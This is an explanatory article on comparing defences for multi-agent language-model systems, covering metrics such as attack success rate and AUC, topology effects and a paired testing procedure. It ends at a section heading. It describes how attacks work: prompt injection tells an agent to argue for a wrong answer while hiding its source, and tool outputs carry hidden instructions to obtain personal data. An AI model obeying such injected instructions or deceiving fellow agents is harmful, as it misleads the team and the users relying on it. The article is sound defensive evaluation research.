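# How to compare defences for multi-agent LLM systems fairly

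## What is compared when two defences of a multi-agent system are tested?

A multi-agent system (MAS) is a team of agents that exchange messages over one or more rounds to solve a task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, usually a memory of earlier exchanges, and sometimes external tools such as web search. Such teams can outperform a single agent at reasoning, programming and decision-making, but their agents also pass on one another's mistakes. If an attacker rewrites one agent's instructions so that it argues for a wrong answer, the agents it sends messages to may adopt that answer and pass it on until the whole team settles on it.

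Since early 2025, researchers have published several defences that monitor the messages in a team of agents, look for corrupted agents and try to limit the damage. To test a new defence, they usually simulate a team, corrupt some of its members, run the new defence and a few older ones, and compare the scores in a table. To understand the table, a reader needs to know how the team works, what the attack does to it, how each defence responds and how the researchers measure success.

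### The team as a graph

Researchers in this field describe a team as a directed graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges are one-way message channels. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each agent by its language model (the backbone), its role or persona, its memory and its tools. The pattern of edges, or topology, is recorded in an adjacency matrix A, a square table with one row and one column per agent. In *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Aᵢⱼ = 1 when agent i receives messages from agent j, and Aᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise.

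Shi and colleagues use a standard team of eight agents, so A has 64 entries. In a one-way chain, only seven of these are 1, because each agent after the first receives only from the one before it. A star links one central agent to all the others, and a tree branches out from a root. For a random topology, they set the sparsity to 0.5, which leaves about half of the possible links in place.

Suppose the eight agents form the one-way chain and receive a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B, and an attacker has made agent 1 argue for D. Each agent first writes an answer on its own. Three rounds of messages follow. In each round, an agent sees the question and its neighbours' replies from the previous round, then writes a new reply. In round 1, agent 2 reads the argument for D and may change its answer. Agent 3 can pick up the error from agent 2 in round 2, and agent 4 from agent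 3 in round 3. By the end of round 3, agents 5 to 8 have read nothing influenced by the attack. If the attacked agent is instead at the centre of a star and sends messages to all the others, seven agents read its argument in round 1.

The order in which agents speak matters as much as which agents are connected. In Wang and colleagues' formal description, agents speak in a fixed order within each round, each one after the agents it listens to, so an error could pass down the whole chain in a single round. At the end, a rule turns the eight replies into one answer, for instance by taking a majority vote, having one agent write a summary, or using the last agent's reply.

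### Where the attacks enter

Three attacks recur in this literature, and they differ in the part of the agent that the experimenter corrupts.

Prompt injection changes the agent's instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, the attacked agent receives a prompt containing an answer, described as certainly right, and an instruction to persuade the other agents with reasons while hiding where the answer came from. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the agent receives a cruder instruction to contradict the other agents even when they are correct.

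Memory poisoning plants false material in what an agent remembers or retrieves, without changing its role. In these tests, the attacked agent has the instructions of an ordinary helpful assistant plus some misleading passages, and it tries to convince the other agents of what it read in them. Its messages may therefore contain little that looks hostile.

In a tool attack, an external tool introduces the corruption. The test cases come from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains a hidden instruction, for example to obtain someone's personal data. The attacked agent extracts the instruction and passes it on. Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which the attack had failed against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

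Shi and colleagues add communication hijacking, in which the attacker alters a message on its way between two sound agents.

The experimenter chooses which agents to corrupt, and those choices supply the labels for scoring a detector. But Wang and colleagues describe the set of affected agents as growing from round to round, and an agent that has merely adopted a wrong answer may write much the same messages as the agent that introduced it. If the labels cover only the original targets, a detector loses points for flagging an agent that was misled later, even though silencing that agent might help the team.

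### What a defence does

A defence in this family identifies the attacked agents (detection) and limits what they can do to the rest (remediation). G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, does both at the end of every round, and most later defences are modelled on it.

G-Safeguard starts by converting the conversation into vectors (lists of numbers) with a text-embedding model, which gives passages of similar meaning similar vectors. It embeds each agent's current and earlier replies and attaches the result to that agent's node in a graph whose edges show who speaks to whom. It also embeds the messages sent from one agent to another, and a learned function merges them into a single vector for that edge.

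A graph neural network then processes this graph in layers. In each layer it recomputes the vector hᵢ of agent i from the old vector and from those of the agents that send messages to i:

hᵢ ← COMB( hᵢ , AGGR{ ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) } )

Here j runs over the senders, ψ joins a sender's vector hⱼ with the vector eᵢⱼ of the connecting edge, AGGR pools the results, and COMB merges the pool with agent i's previous vector. After two layers, an agent's vector carries information from agents two steps upstream. A scoring function then converts each vector into a probability that the agent is under attack. The method is called topology-guided because an agent's score depends on both its own words and the agents upstream of it.

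The network learns to recognise attacks from labelled examples. To produce these, Wang and colleagues combined benchmark questions with communication graphs of varying density, sampled 800 of these combinations, placed attackers in the teams and recorded the conversations. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, a loss that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. They trained the detector only on conversations from teams running on GPT-4o-mini, then applied it to teams running on four other backbone models.

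For remediation, G-Safeguard deletes the outgoing edges of every flagged agent before the next round. A flagged agent still receives messages and writes replies, but no other agent reads those replies. The G-Safeguard paper acknowledges that an attack has already compromised some agents by the time the method identifies an attacker. The method therefore slows the spread of an attack but cannot prevent the first breach.

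### How the authors count success

Attack success rate (ASR) measures harm, and lower is better. Wang and colleagues define it as the proportion of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. If three of eight agents give a wrong answer, ASR for that question is 37.5%. The reported figure is an average over many questions. ASR@3 means the rate after the third round of messages.

That definition counts every incorrect answer, including those not caused by persuasion. In their chain of GPT-4o-mini agents on CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ASR was 29.06% before any message had passed. It rose to 45.93% after three rounds without a defence and ended at 27.50% with G-Safeguard. The starting figure cannot reflect persuasion, since no agent had yet read another's reply. Even a perfect defence would therefore not bring ASR to zero, so there is less room for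 improvement than the full percentage. Shi and colleagues count tasks on which the attack succeeds instead of agents, so the same conversation can yield a different ASR in their tables.

Task accuracy (ACC) measures whether the team still does its work. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, Shi and colleagues count the team as correct when at least half of its agents give the right answer, and ACC is the percentage of questions the team gets right. Because of this threshold, one agent's answer can decide whether the team is counted as correct. If three agents in a team of eight are attacked and argue for a wrong option, four of the other five must answer correctly, so the team fails if two of them are persuaded.

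AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only detection. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked agent a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. With three attacked and five normal agents, there are 3 × 5 = 15 attacked-normal pairs. A detector that ranks 12 of them correctly has an AUC of 12/15, or 80%, while random guessing gives 50% on average.

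A good AUC and a low ASR need not go together. In *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose detector called DOMINANT reached an AUC of 47.11% on CSQA with prompt injection in a chain, slightly worse than guessing. Yet ASR@3 fell from 42.33% without a defence to 30.33% with DOMINANT. Flagging agents at random would probably produce part of this drop. The experiments flagged three agents in every system, and three random picks from a team of eight will include on average about 1.1 of three attackers. Cutting links also leaves fewer routes for a wrong answer to spread, whichever agents are isolated. An improvement over no defence is therefore weak evidence that the detector can identify attackers, and it would be useful to add a trial that isolates three agents at random to these comparisons.

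### How side-by-side testing arose

*G-Safeguard* (February 2025) compares a system with the defence to the same system without it, and its results tables include no rival defence. The tests were otherwise broad, covering five backbones, four topologies, and transfer from teams of eight agents to teams of up to 80. In a team of 65, the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds was 50.77% without the defence and 11.54% with it. But under the tool attack with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the backbone, ASR ended higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies, for example 29.16% against 20.83% in the chain.

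BlindGuard, published later in 2025, learns from normal conversations alone, since real operators rarely have labelled attacks to train on. To show what their design added, Miao and colleagues ran three existing detectors for general graphs, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM, on the agent graph. They also included G-Safeguard but called it an upper bound, because it had been trained on labelled attacks.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presented XG-Guard, which examines single words as well as whole replies. The paper reused the earlier settings and the full list of rival defences, and added BlindGuard. SAIGuard followed in June 2026, and its comparison added XG-Guard to the list. SAIGuard intervenes on suspicious messages and leaves the agents connected.

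| Work | Run beside the new method | Attacks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No defence | Prompt, memory, tool | ASR, accuracy |
| Miao and colleagues | No defence, DOMINANT, PREM, TAM, G-Safeguard | Prompt, memory, tool | AUC, ASR |
| Pan and colleagues | All of these and BlindGuard | Prompt, memory, tool | AUC, ASR, accuracy |
| Shi and colleagues | All of these and XG-Guard | Prompt, memory, tool, hijacked messages | ACC, ASR |

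G-Safeguard is called an "upper bound" because it has an information advantage, but other defences can still score better. Pan and colleagues also use the label, though XG-Guard beats G-Safeguard in several places in their table. For example, with poisoned memory on CSQA in a chain, ASR@3 was 2.67% for XG-Guard and 5.67% for G-Safeguard. Shi and colleagues don't use the label and list G-Safeguard as one of six baselines. Their average ASR over four attacks and four topologies was 34.62% without a defence, 17.36% with G-Safeguard, 16.51% with XG-Guard and 5.37% with SAIGuard.

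A shared list of rivals makes it easier to follow progress from one paper to the next. But later papers also inherit any weakness in the set-up, and the people who might notice it are partly the same from paper to paper. Yixin Liu and Rui Miao co-authored all three later papers, and Liu also co-authored PREM, one of the general detectors that these papers use as a baseline. This overlap is normal in a young field and no sign of bad faith, but agreement among the three papers does not amount to independent confirmation.

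### Equal conditions, equal treatment and validity

For a fair test, Shi and colleagues explicitly require all the baselines to work with the same number of agents, the same roles and the same communication topology. Elsewhere in the appendix, they extend this rule to the share of attackers, the task inputs, the number of dialogue turns and the backbone. These equal conditions ensure that no defence gets an easier team or a milder attack, and without them a gap between two scores would mean very little.

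A fair comparison also requires treating the defences equally. Two defences can be tested in the same eight-agent chain and still differ in the information they are given, how carefully they were tuned and what they are allowed to do when they find a problem. G-Safeguard was trained on labelled attacks, whereas BlindGuard and XG-Guard were trained only on clean conversations. Miao and colleagues flag three agents in their tests because exactly three are corrupt, a number that an operator would not have. SAIGuard can replace a bad message while its rivals can only cut a link, so final scores reflect both how well each defence detects problems and how much its repair disrupts the system.

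A comparison that is fair in both of these respects may still produce a ranking that holds only for GPT-4o-mini agents answering benchmark questions while three of them follow a scripted attack. An attacker who has studied the defence could write different messages, and a deployed team of agents may have tools, permissions and working habits that no benchmark reproduces. Miao and colleagues list the restriction to simulated environments as the first limitation of their evaluation.

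## Why must every defence face the same topology, roles and number of agents?

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on who talks to whom in a team, even without a defence. When Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard, they also used prompt injection to attack unprotected teams of GPT-4o-mini agents on CSQA. After three rounds, ASR was 33.00% in a tree, 42.33% in a chain and 50.33% in a star. Only the links between agents changed, while the language model, the task and the number of attackers stayed the same.

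This 17-point range is wider than the benefit of many defences. BlindGuard lowered ASR on the tree by 9 points, to 24.00%. If two defences ran on different graphs, a useful one could look worse than no defence. TAM, a general graph detector, ended at 35.33% on the random graph, which is above the 33.00% of the unprotected tree. But the unprotected team on the random graph ended at 42.00%, so TAM lowered ASR there by almost 7 points.

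### Topology affects the ranking too

A reader cannot correct for topology by subtracting a fixed amount, because the results show that the difference in vulnerability between stars and trees is not constant. The table below gives Miao and colleagues' ASR figures, in per cent, for unprotected teams of GPT-4o-mini agents after three rounds. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects, and PoisonRAG pairs questions with false passages for the attacked agent to read.

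| Attack and task | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 42.33 | 33.00 | 50.33 | 42.00 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 38.33 | 32.00 | 39.00 | 41.00 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 9.83 | 10.20 | 12.89 | 14.48 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 48.00 | 45.05 | 43.57 | 39.78 |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 22.33 | 18.00 | 26.00 | 24.67 |
| Memory poisoning, CSQA | 26.67 | 21.33 | 27.00 | 24.00 |

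The star had the highest ASR in three rows, the random graph in two and the chain in one. The random graph was the safest of the four under the tool attack but the most dangerous under prompt injection on MMLU and GSM8K.

Shi and colleagues found an even sharper reversal in their tests of SAIGuard. Without a defence, memory poisoning succeeded least often in the chain (40.25%) and most often in the star (60.63%), while communication hijacking succeeded most often in the chain (20.94%) and least often in the star (7.19%). One possible reason is that the hub of a star reads messages from all the other agents, so it can compare an altered message with several sound ones. An agent in a one-way chain reads only one message per round, so it has nothing to compare an altered message with.

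The ranking of defences also changes with the topology. With prompt injection on MMLU, the general detector DOMINANT did slightly better than BlindGuard on the tree (19.33% against 20.67%, where lower is better) but much worse on the star (26.67% against 20.33%). In Shi and colleagues' results, averaged over four attacks, G-Safeguard had a lower ASR than XG-Guard on the chain (15.44% against 16.85%) but a higher one on the tree (18.57% against 16.58%). XG-Guard has a slightly better overall average, but that average weights the four topologies equally, so an operator who runs only chains would have reason to prefer G-Safeguard.

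SAIGuard's lead depends less on topology. It had the lowest average ASR on all four topologies, between 4.60% and 6.64%. But with prompt injection on the star topology, its ASR ended at 10.19%, higher than G-Safeguard's 7.09%.

A separate research group found that topology also had large effects with a different kind of defence. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, keep every agent in the team but give more weight to those that have contributed to good answers in the past. They tested teams of five agents, three of them attackers. With Qwen2.5, a small open model, the defended team answered 75.5% of GSM8K questions correctly when six random links connected the agents and 60.0% when they formed a chain. On open-ended research questions, the chain did better, scoring 90.0% compared with 59.0% for the random links.

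Ebrahimi and colleagues arrange the agents in that chain by their current credibility scores, so the defence helps to choose its own topology. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard also change the topology when they cut links. Comparisons should therefore give every defence the same starting topology and treat any later change to it as part of the defence.

### The attackers' positions in the graph

A topology's name doesn't specify which agents the experimenter corrupts. In a star, this choice could matter as much as the difference between a star and a tree. Suppose a team of eight has three attackers, and the hub exchanges messages with seven leaves. If the hub is an attacker, all five honest agents are leaves, and in round 1 each of them reads only the hub's reply.

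If all three attackers are leaves, only the hub reads their replies in round 1, and it also reads the replies of four honest leaves. The wrong answer can reach those four leaves only if the hub accepts it, and not before round 2.

An experimenter who picks three of the eight agents at random will corrupt the hub in 37.5% of teams on average. Suppose that ASR is 80% when the hub is corrupt and 30% otherwise, and that two defences have no effect. If each defence is tested on its own 100 random teams, one set could easily, by chance, contain 33 corrupt hubs and the other 42. The ASRs would then be 46.5% and 51.0%. This gap of 4.5 points is larger than the 3.66 points that separated BlindGuard from TAM on the CSQA chain.

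Shi and colleagues list the attacker ratio among the conditions they kept identical, but not the attackers' positions. Wang and colleagues write only that they assigned the attacker role to certain agents. The comparison is sound if the code uses the same positions for every defence, but a reader cannot confirm this from either paper.

Random graphs add a second source of luck. In Shi and colleagues' version, about half of the possible links are present. If each link has a 50% chance of being present, an honest agent has a 7 in 8 chance of hearing from at least one of three attackers in round 1. On average, 4.4 of the five honest agents therefore hear an attacker directly, compared with 2.5 in a two-way star and 1.9 in a one-way chain.

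In Miao and colleagues' CSQA tests with prompt injection, the random graph was as safe as the chain and safer than the star, although exposure alone would make it the most dangerous of the three. This may be because an honest agent in the random graph also hears from two other honest agents on average, whereas the leaves around a corrupt hub in the star hear only from the hub.

These averages hide large differences between individual graphs. One draw may link an attacker to six other agents, while the next links it to only one. Other researchers therefore can't repeat a test from the description "random topology" alone. Researchers need to save each adjacency matrix and use the same matrices for every defence.

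Miao and colleagues describe a case in which the star topology affected the result more than the detector did. The agents had to say where an aristocratic fox hunter might live, with England among the options. BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest hub and cut its outgoing links. This mistake protected the team because the leaves were linked only to the hub. An attacker on a leaf could still send its wrong answer to the hub, but the hub could no longer pass it on.

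Silencing the hub also ended the collaboration, because the leaves received no more messages. A rule that always silences the hub would block the same route in every star without reading any messages. It would be a useful extra baseline, since any detector worth running on a star should beat it. On a random graph, the same mistake offers much less protection, because the wrong answer can travel along other paths.

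### Agent count and attacker share

When researchers test a defence on larger teams, they can keep either the number of attackers or their share of the team constant. If the number stays at three, attackers make up 37.5% of a team of eight, 15% of a team of 20 and 6% of a team of 50. A defence that then scores better with 50 agents than with eight may cope well with large teams, or it may only have faced a much smaller share of attackers.

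Miao and colleagues used three attackers in all their tests, including those of BlindGuard against poisoned memory in teams of 20 and 50 agents. With 20 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds fell from 29.51% without a defence to 5.57% with BlindGuard. With 50 agents, it fell from 20.92% to 3.76%.

Surprisingly, ASR without a defence barely changed as the attackers' share shrank from 37.5% in teams of eight to 6% in the larger teams. The unprotected teams of eight had ended between 18.00% and 26.00% on the same task. A small group of attackers in a large team evidently coincides with many wrong answers, though some of the agents that gave them may have been wrong from the start. Miao and colleagues do not name the topology of the larger teams, so it is harder to tell how far the attack could spread.

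Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on teams of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 agents, but they do not report the number or share of attackers. Judging by their percentages, the share may have been fixed at 20%. All the percentages for 65 agents are whole multiples of 1/260, as they would be if 52 honest agents each answered five questions, which would leave 13 attackers. Most of the percentages for 80 agents fit 16 attackers in the same way. This is still a guess, because a few of the percentages for smaller teams do not fit the pattern and other explanations are possible.

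The same results show that team size was not the only thing that changed. Before any messages passed, ASR in the unprotected team was zero with 20, 35 or 50 agents, but 9.62% with 65. After three rounds, it was 23.00% with 50 agents, 50.77% with 65 and 22.81% with 80. Team size alone would not explain this rise and fall. The group of 65 may have received harder questions or a more vulnerable graph. Wang and colleagues also moved from a debate format to one in which all linked agents communicate, so these results don't directly extend their eight-agent tests.

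SAIGuard's scaling test covers chains, trees and stars of 20, 50 and 80 agents. Shi and colleagues present the results only as curves and do not state the number of attackers. Their default for all experiments is three attack instances. If that default applied here, the attackers' share fell from 15% with 20 agents to 3.75% with 80.

| Scaling test | Team sizes | Attackers | Run beside the defence |
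|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | Not stated; perhaps about 20% | No defence |
| Miao and colleagues | 20, 50 | Three in each team (15% and 6%) | No defence |
| Shi and colleagues | 20, 50, 80 | Not stated; three by default | No defence, XG-Guard |

These tests are evidence that each defence can still reduce harm in a larger team. They are not enough to rank the defences at that scale, because only SAIGuard's test includes a competing defence, and it includes just one.

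To separate the effect of team size from the effect of the proportion of attackers, an experimenter would run each team size twice. Teams of 8, 16 and 48 are convenient because 37.5% of each is a whole number. In the first series, the experimenter corrupts three agents in every team to measure how the impact of a fixed number of attackers changes as the team grows. In the second, the experimenter corrupts 3, 6 and 18 agents to measure the effect of team size when the proportion of attackers stays the same.

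The effect of adding agents depends on how they are linked. In a random graph with half of all possible links, an agent hears from an average of 3.5 others in a team of eight and 24.5 in a team of 50. Its prompt becomes much longer, and any single attacker's message makes up a smaller share of it. In a one-way chain, an agent hears from at most one other agent, whatever the team size. If messages advance one step per round, three attackers in a chain of 80 can influence at most nine honest agents in three rounds. At least 68 others are safe because the experiment ends before the attack can reach them.

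### Shared prompts and specialised roles

Keeping roles identical across defences is easy when a team has few distinct roles. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, all honest agents receive the same instructions for a given attack and type of task. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt gives each agent a number and tells it to work with the others on the answer. Miao and colleagues adopted the same prompt structures. A typical team therefore has five nearly identical honest agents and three agents with a different assignment.

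Using the same set of roles for every defence makes the comparison fair. But if all the honest agents in a team have the same role, their replies tend to be similar, which makes the attackers easier to find. In practice, a team may divide the work between different roles, such as planner, programmer and critic. A good critic disagrees with the other agents, and a programmer may answer mostly in code, so both can look unusual even when they are honest.

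BlindGuard's scoring rule shows how this could cause a false alarm. It gives agent i the anomaly score

s(vᵢ) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where N is the number of agents, zᵢ is the vector that the detector has computed for agent i, and sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The sum runs over the whole team. An agent that resembles the others gets a low score, and an outlier gets a high one.

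Suppose a team has four honest analysts, one honest critic and three attackers who stay on topic. The analysts' vectors have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the attackers' have a similarity of 0.7 to the analysts' and to one another, and the critic's has a similarity of 0.5 to everyone else's. The critic then scores −0.56, each attacker −0.71 and each analyst −0.79. A detector that must flag the three highest-scoring agents will flag the critic and two attackers, and miss the third attacker. Training on clean conversations from the same specialised team might reduce this problem, since BlindGuard's training pulls the vectors of normal agents together. But the published tests with near-identical agents can't show whether it does.

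Honest agents can look odd even when they share a role. Miao and colleagues examined BlindGuard's errors on a question about the chance that a boy would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged some honest agents as outliers when they gave a bare calculation or added an assumption of their own. It missed some attackers that raised plausible points, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. This is a single question, but one would fear the same errors in a specialised team, where honest agents are likely to differ more.

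Wang and colleagues also tested G-Safeguard on a team with different roles, using CAMEL, a framework in which language-model agents play assigned characters. They placed attackers among the agents, and G-Safeguard recognised them with over 80% accuracy on both CSQA and MMLU with several backbone models.

This is encouraging, but the test includes no other defence, so it does not show how this one compares. It reports only recognition accuracy, which does not show whether the attack did less harm or whether the team still completed its task. It also gives no separate error rate for honest agents in unusual roles. If three of eight agents were corrupt and accuracy counted all eight, a detector that labelled every agent honest would score 62.5%.

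The result is also hard to generalise, because G-Safeguard was trained on labelled attacks, so it can look for signs of an attack instead of flagging whatever differs from the group. BlindGuard and the general detectors depend much more on honest agents resembling one another. A fair test of specialised teams would run every defence on the same set of roles. It would also fix each role's position in the topology and which agent the experimenter corrupts, because a corrupt planner at the hub could do more damage than a corrupt proofreader at the edge.

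### Backbone, task, attack prompt and rounds

The choice of backbone can change ASR more than the choice of topology. In Miao and colleagues' tests of prompt injection on CSQA with the random graph, an unprotected team of GPT-4o-mini agents ended with an ASR of 42.00%, while a team using Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, ended at 75.3%. BlindGuard lowered the Qwen3-8B figure to 46.0%, which is still higher than that of the unprotected GPT-4o-mini team. Miao and colleagues report that detection quality was similar with the two models, so the extra harm came mainly from the Qwen3-8B agents being easier to mislead.

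Wang and colleagues ran the same attack with five backbones. The table gives ASR in per cent after three rounds for their unprotected teams.

| Backbone | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.93 | 45.31 | 48.75 | 54.23 |
| GPT-4o | 34.67 | 34.00 | 40.95 | 44.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.22 | 56.33 | 55.64 | 53.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50.00 | 42.95 | 56.81 | 41.14 |
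| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.31 | 63.43 | 74.37 | 76.25 |

The most dangerous topology differs between models. The random graph was the safest of the four for Claude 3.5 Haiku but the worst for DeepSeek-V3. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence of which graph will be hardest to defend with another.

DeepSeek-V3's results also show that accuracy before discussion and resistance to persuasion are separate qualities. On the random graph, 23.75% of its agents were wrong before exchanging any messages, compared with 28.75% for GPT-4o-mini. After three rounds, DeepSeek-V3 was 22 points worse. The attackers ran on the same backbone as their targets, so DeepSeek-V3's honest agents may have been easier to persuade, its attackers more persuasive, or both. Changing the backbone of only one side at a time could distinguish these explanations.

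The backbone model and role prompts also affect accuracy when nobody is attacking. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) tested teams without attacks, using one centralised topology on five benchmarks. Moving from the smallest model tested to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the average score from 58.80 to 68.17. Optimising the role prompts with MASPO, with the model fixed, added about 1.4 to 1.6 points. These differences give an idea of how much error an unmatched backbone or a reworded role could introduce into a comparison of task accuracy.

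The task can limit how much any defence can achieve. Under the tool attack in a star topology, an unprotected GPT-4o team ended with an ASR of only 6.67%, so even a perfect defence could not lower it by more than 6.67 percentage points. A Llama 3.1 70B team ended at 70.69%, but 49.14% of its agents had already misbehaved before the first exchange of messages. The cases were selected because they had failed against GPT-4o-mini, but they were not equally harmless for other models.

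Attack prompts should also be held constant. ASR is much lower on GSM8K than on CSQA, but Wang and colleagues also gave the attackers cruder instructions on GSM8K, so the results cannot show whether agents are harder to mislead about mathematics.

The number of rounds must match as well. On the random graph with CSQA, BlindGuard had a lower ASR than TAM in every round, but comparing TAM after one round (28.3%) with BlindGuard after three (30.0%) would favour TAM. Miao and colleagues' published results may contain this kind of error. In their main table, the detector PREM beats BlindGuard on the CSQA tree, with an ASR of 22.67% against 24.00%. Their appendix gives PREM 22.7% after two rounds and 26.7% after three, so the main table probably uses PREM's figure from the wrong round.

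### A paired procedure

Matching the settings on paper does not guarantee that two defences start from the same position. Wang and colleagues' results happen to let us check this, because they include ASR for the first answers, which the agents write before reading any messages and before G-Safeguard has cut any links. ASR for these answers should therefore be the same with and without the defence, apart from chance.

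Before the defence acts, attack success rates (ASR) in protected and unprotected runs are often close. But for Llama 3.1 70B in a star topology under the tool attack, ASR at that point was 49.14% in the unprotected runs and 38.79% in the runs with G-Safeguard. After three rounds, the figures were 70.69% and 49.14%. Almost half of the final 21.55-point gap was therefore present before G-Safeguard had done anything. The early gap may not carry through in full to the final result, but G-Safeguard began that test with an advantage unrelated to its design.

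A paired test avoids this problem by running every defence on the same teams and comparing the results team by team. Shi and colleagues used a simple form of pairing in a six-agent pilot study, comparing a normal run with an attacked run under the same task, topology and roles. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their method with three baselines on the same topology and agents, so only the way of combining the answers differed.

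1. **Write down each team before running anything.** The record contains the question, the adjacency matrix, each agent's role and place in the graph, the backbone and its settings, the order of speaking, the number of rounds and the rule for the final answer.

2. **Choose the attackers and save their material.** This includes their positions, their prompts, the wrong answer they will argue for and any poisoned passages. In a star, the experimenter decides how many teams will have a corrupt hub. In other graphs, the record should show how many agents each attacker can reach directly.

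3. **Generate the first answers once.** The honest agents have not read any messages at this stage, so every defence can start from the same saved replies. SAIGuard may replace an attacker's prompt before that agent writes anything. In its branch, the attacked agents may therefore need new first answers, but the honest agents can keep theirs.

4. **Branch from the saved state.** One branch continues without a defence. Another isolates randomly chosen agents, as many as the detectors flag. Each remaining branch runs one defence, with the same backbone, settings and number of rounds.

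5. **Run a clean twin of each team.** The twin has the same question, graph and roles but no attack. It reveals how often a defence flags honest agents and how much accuracy it costs when there is nothing to defend against.

6. **Score all branches with the same program.** The program must treat the attackers' own answers in the same way throughout. The researcher then subtracts one defence's result from another's within each team, and only afterwards averages the differences.

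7. **Repeat the branches several times.** Language models can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so two branches may drift apart by luck even if neither defence intervenes. Running the undefended branch twice shows how large this drift is.

In step 6, a team with a corrupt hub affects both sides of the subtraction, so an unlucky placement no longer favours either defence. The remaining differences still need a statistical test for paired data.

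The running time would be manageable, at least for small teams. Miao and colleagues report that three rounds took 0.53 minutes per question without a defence and 0.56 minutes with BlindGuard. At about that speed, 100 teams with seven branches and three repetitions would take roughly 19 hours for one topology and one backbone, not counting the clean twins. The runs are independent, so a laboratory could do many at once.

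After this core comparison, the researcher can change one condition at a time. Moving the same questions and roles from a tree to a star measures the effect of topology. Keeping the star and moving an attacker from a leaf to the hub measures the effect of position. Replacing the identical honest agents with specialists, while keeping the graph and attackers the same, would provide the evidence on roles that the CAMEL test could not.

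## How are general graph anomaly detectors adapted to agent graphs, and is that fair to them?

A paired test gives every defence the same conversations to judge, but a detector designed for a different kind of graph can still be at a disadvantage. Three baselines in the BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard papers are general graph anomaly detectors: DOMINANT (2019), PREM (2023) and TAM (2023). Such detectors look for unusual nodes in networks, such as fraudsters in an online shop.

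On agent teams, these detectors often do little better than guessing. In tests of prompt injection on CSQA by Miao and colleagues, their best AUC was 57.33%, while BlindGuard's never fell below 74.67%. In later tests by Shi and colleagues, DOMINANT, TAM and PREM lowered the average ASR from 34.62% to only 30.68%, 27.27% and 26.51% respectively, while BlindGuard lowered it to 20.29%. General detectors may be too weak for this job, but the adaptation may also have removed the patterns they rely on. Their scoring formulas help to separate these explanations.

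### What the general detectors compute

Each of the three detectors takes a graph with a feature vector xᵢ for every node i and returns an anomaly score for every node. None of them needs labelled anomalies.

DOMINANT is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021), it has an encoder, which condenses links and features into one short vector zᵢ per node, and two decoders, one for the links and one for the features. The link decoder predicts a link between i and j with strength σ(zᵢ·zⱼ), as *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) sets out. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so nodes with similar short vectors get a strong predicted link. Qiao and Pang (2023), in *Truncated Affinity Maximization*, write the anomaly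 score of such a method as

f(vᵢ) = (1 − α) ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖ + α ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖

Here aᵢ is the row of the adjacency matrix that holds node i's links, a hat marks a rebuilt version, and α sets the balance between links and features. The network learns to rebuild common patterns, so a node it rebuilds badly is probably unusual.

PREM rebuilds nothing. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PREM*, compare each node with its surroundings. They first blend the features of nearby nodes:

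X⁽ⁿ⁾ = P X, with P = M ∗ (D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2))ᵏ

Ã is the adjacency matrix with a link from each node to itself, D̃ scales the links by how many each node has, and k is the number of steps over which features travel. The mask M sets the diagonal of the result to zero, so that a node's own features cannot leak into the description of its surroundings. Two linear layers then map the node's own features and the blended features to shorter vectors hᵢ⁽ᵉ⁾ and hᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾, and PREM takes their cosine similarity:

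cᵢ = cos( hᵢ⁽ᵉ⁾, hᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ )

A low cᵢ makes a node suspicious under the homophily assumption, which holds that normal nodes resemble their neighbours.

TAM uses a similar idea. Qiao and Pang found in real datasets that normal nodes resemble their neighbours much more than abnormal nodes do, and they turned this observation into a score:

f(vᵢ) = −(1/|N(vᵢ)|) Σⱼ sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbours N(vᵢ) of node i, and sim is again the cosine similarity. A graph neural network learns the vectors hᵢ through training that raises the similarity between neighbours and lowers it between unlinked nodes.

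Links between normal and abnormal nodes would spoil this training, because the network would learn to make the two kinds alike. To remove suspect links, TAM draws a random threshold for each node between the mean distance over all links in the graph and the largest distance from that node to a neighbour. It cuts a link when the distance between the two nodes exceeds both their thresholds. Qiao and Pang repeat this process to train several models on increasingly trimmed graphs, then combine the models' scores.

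### From one large graph to many small teams

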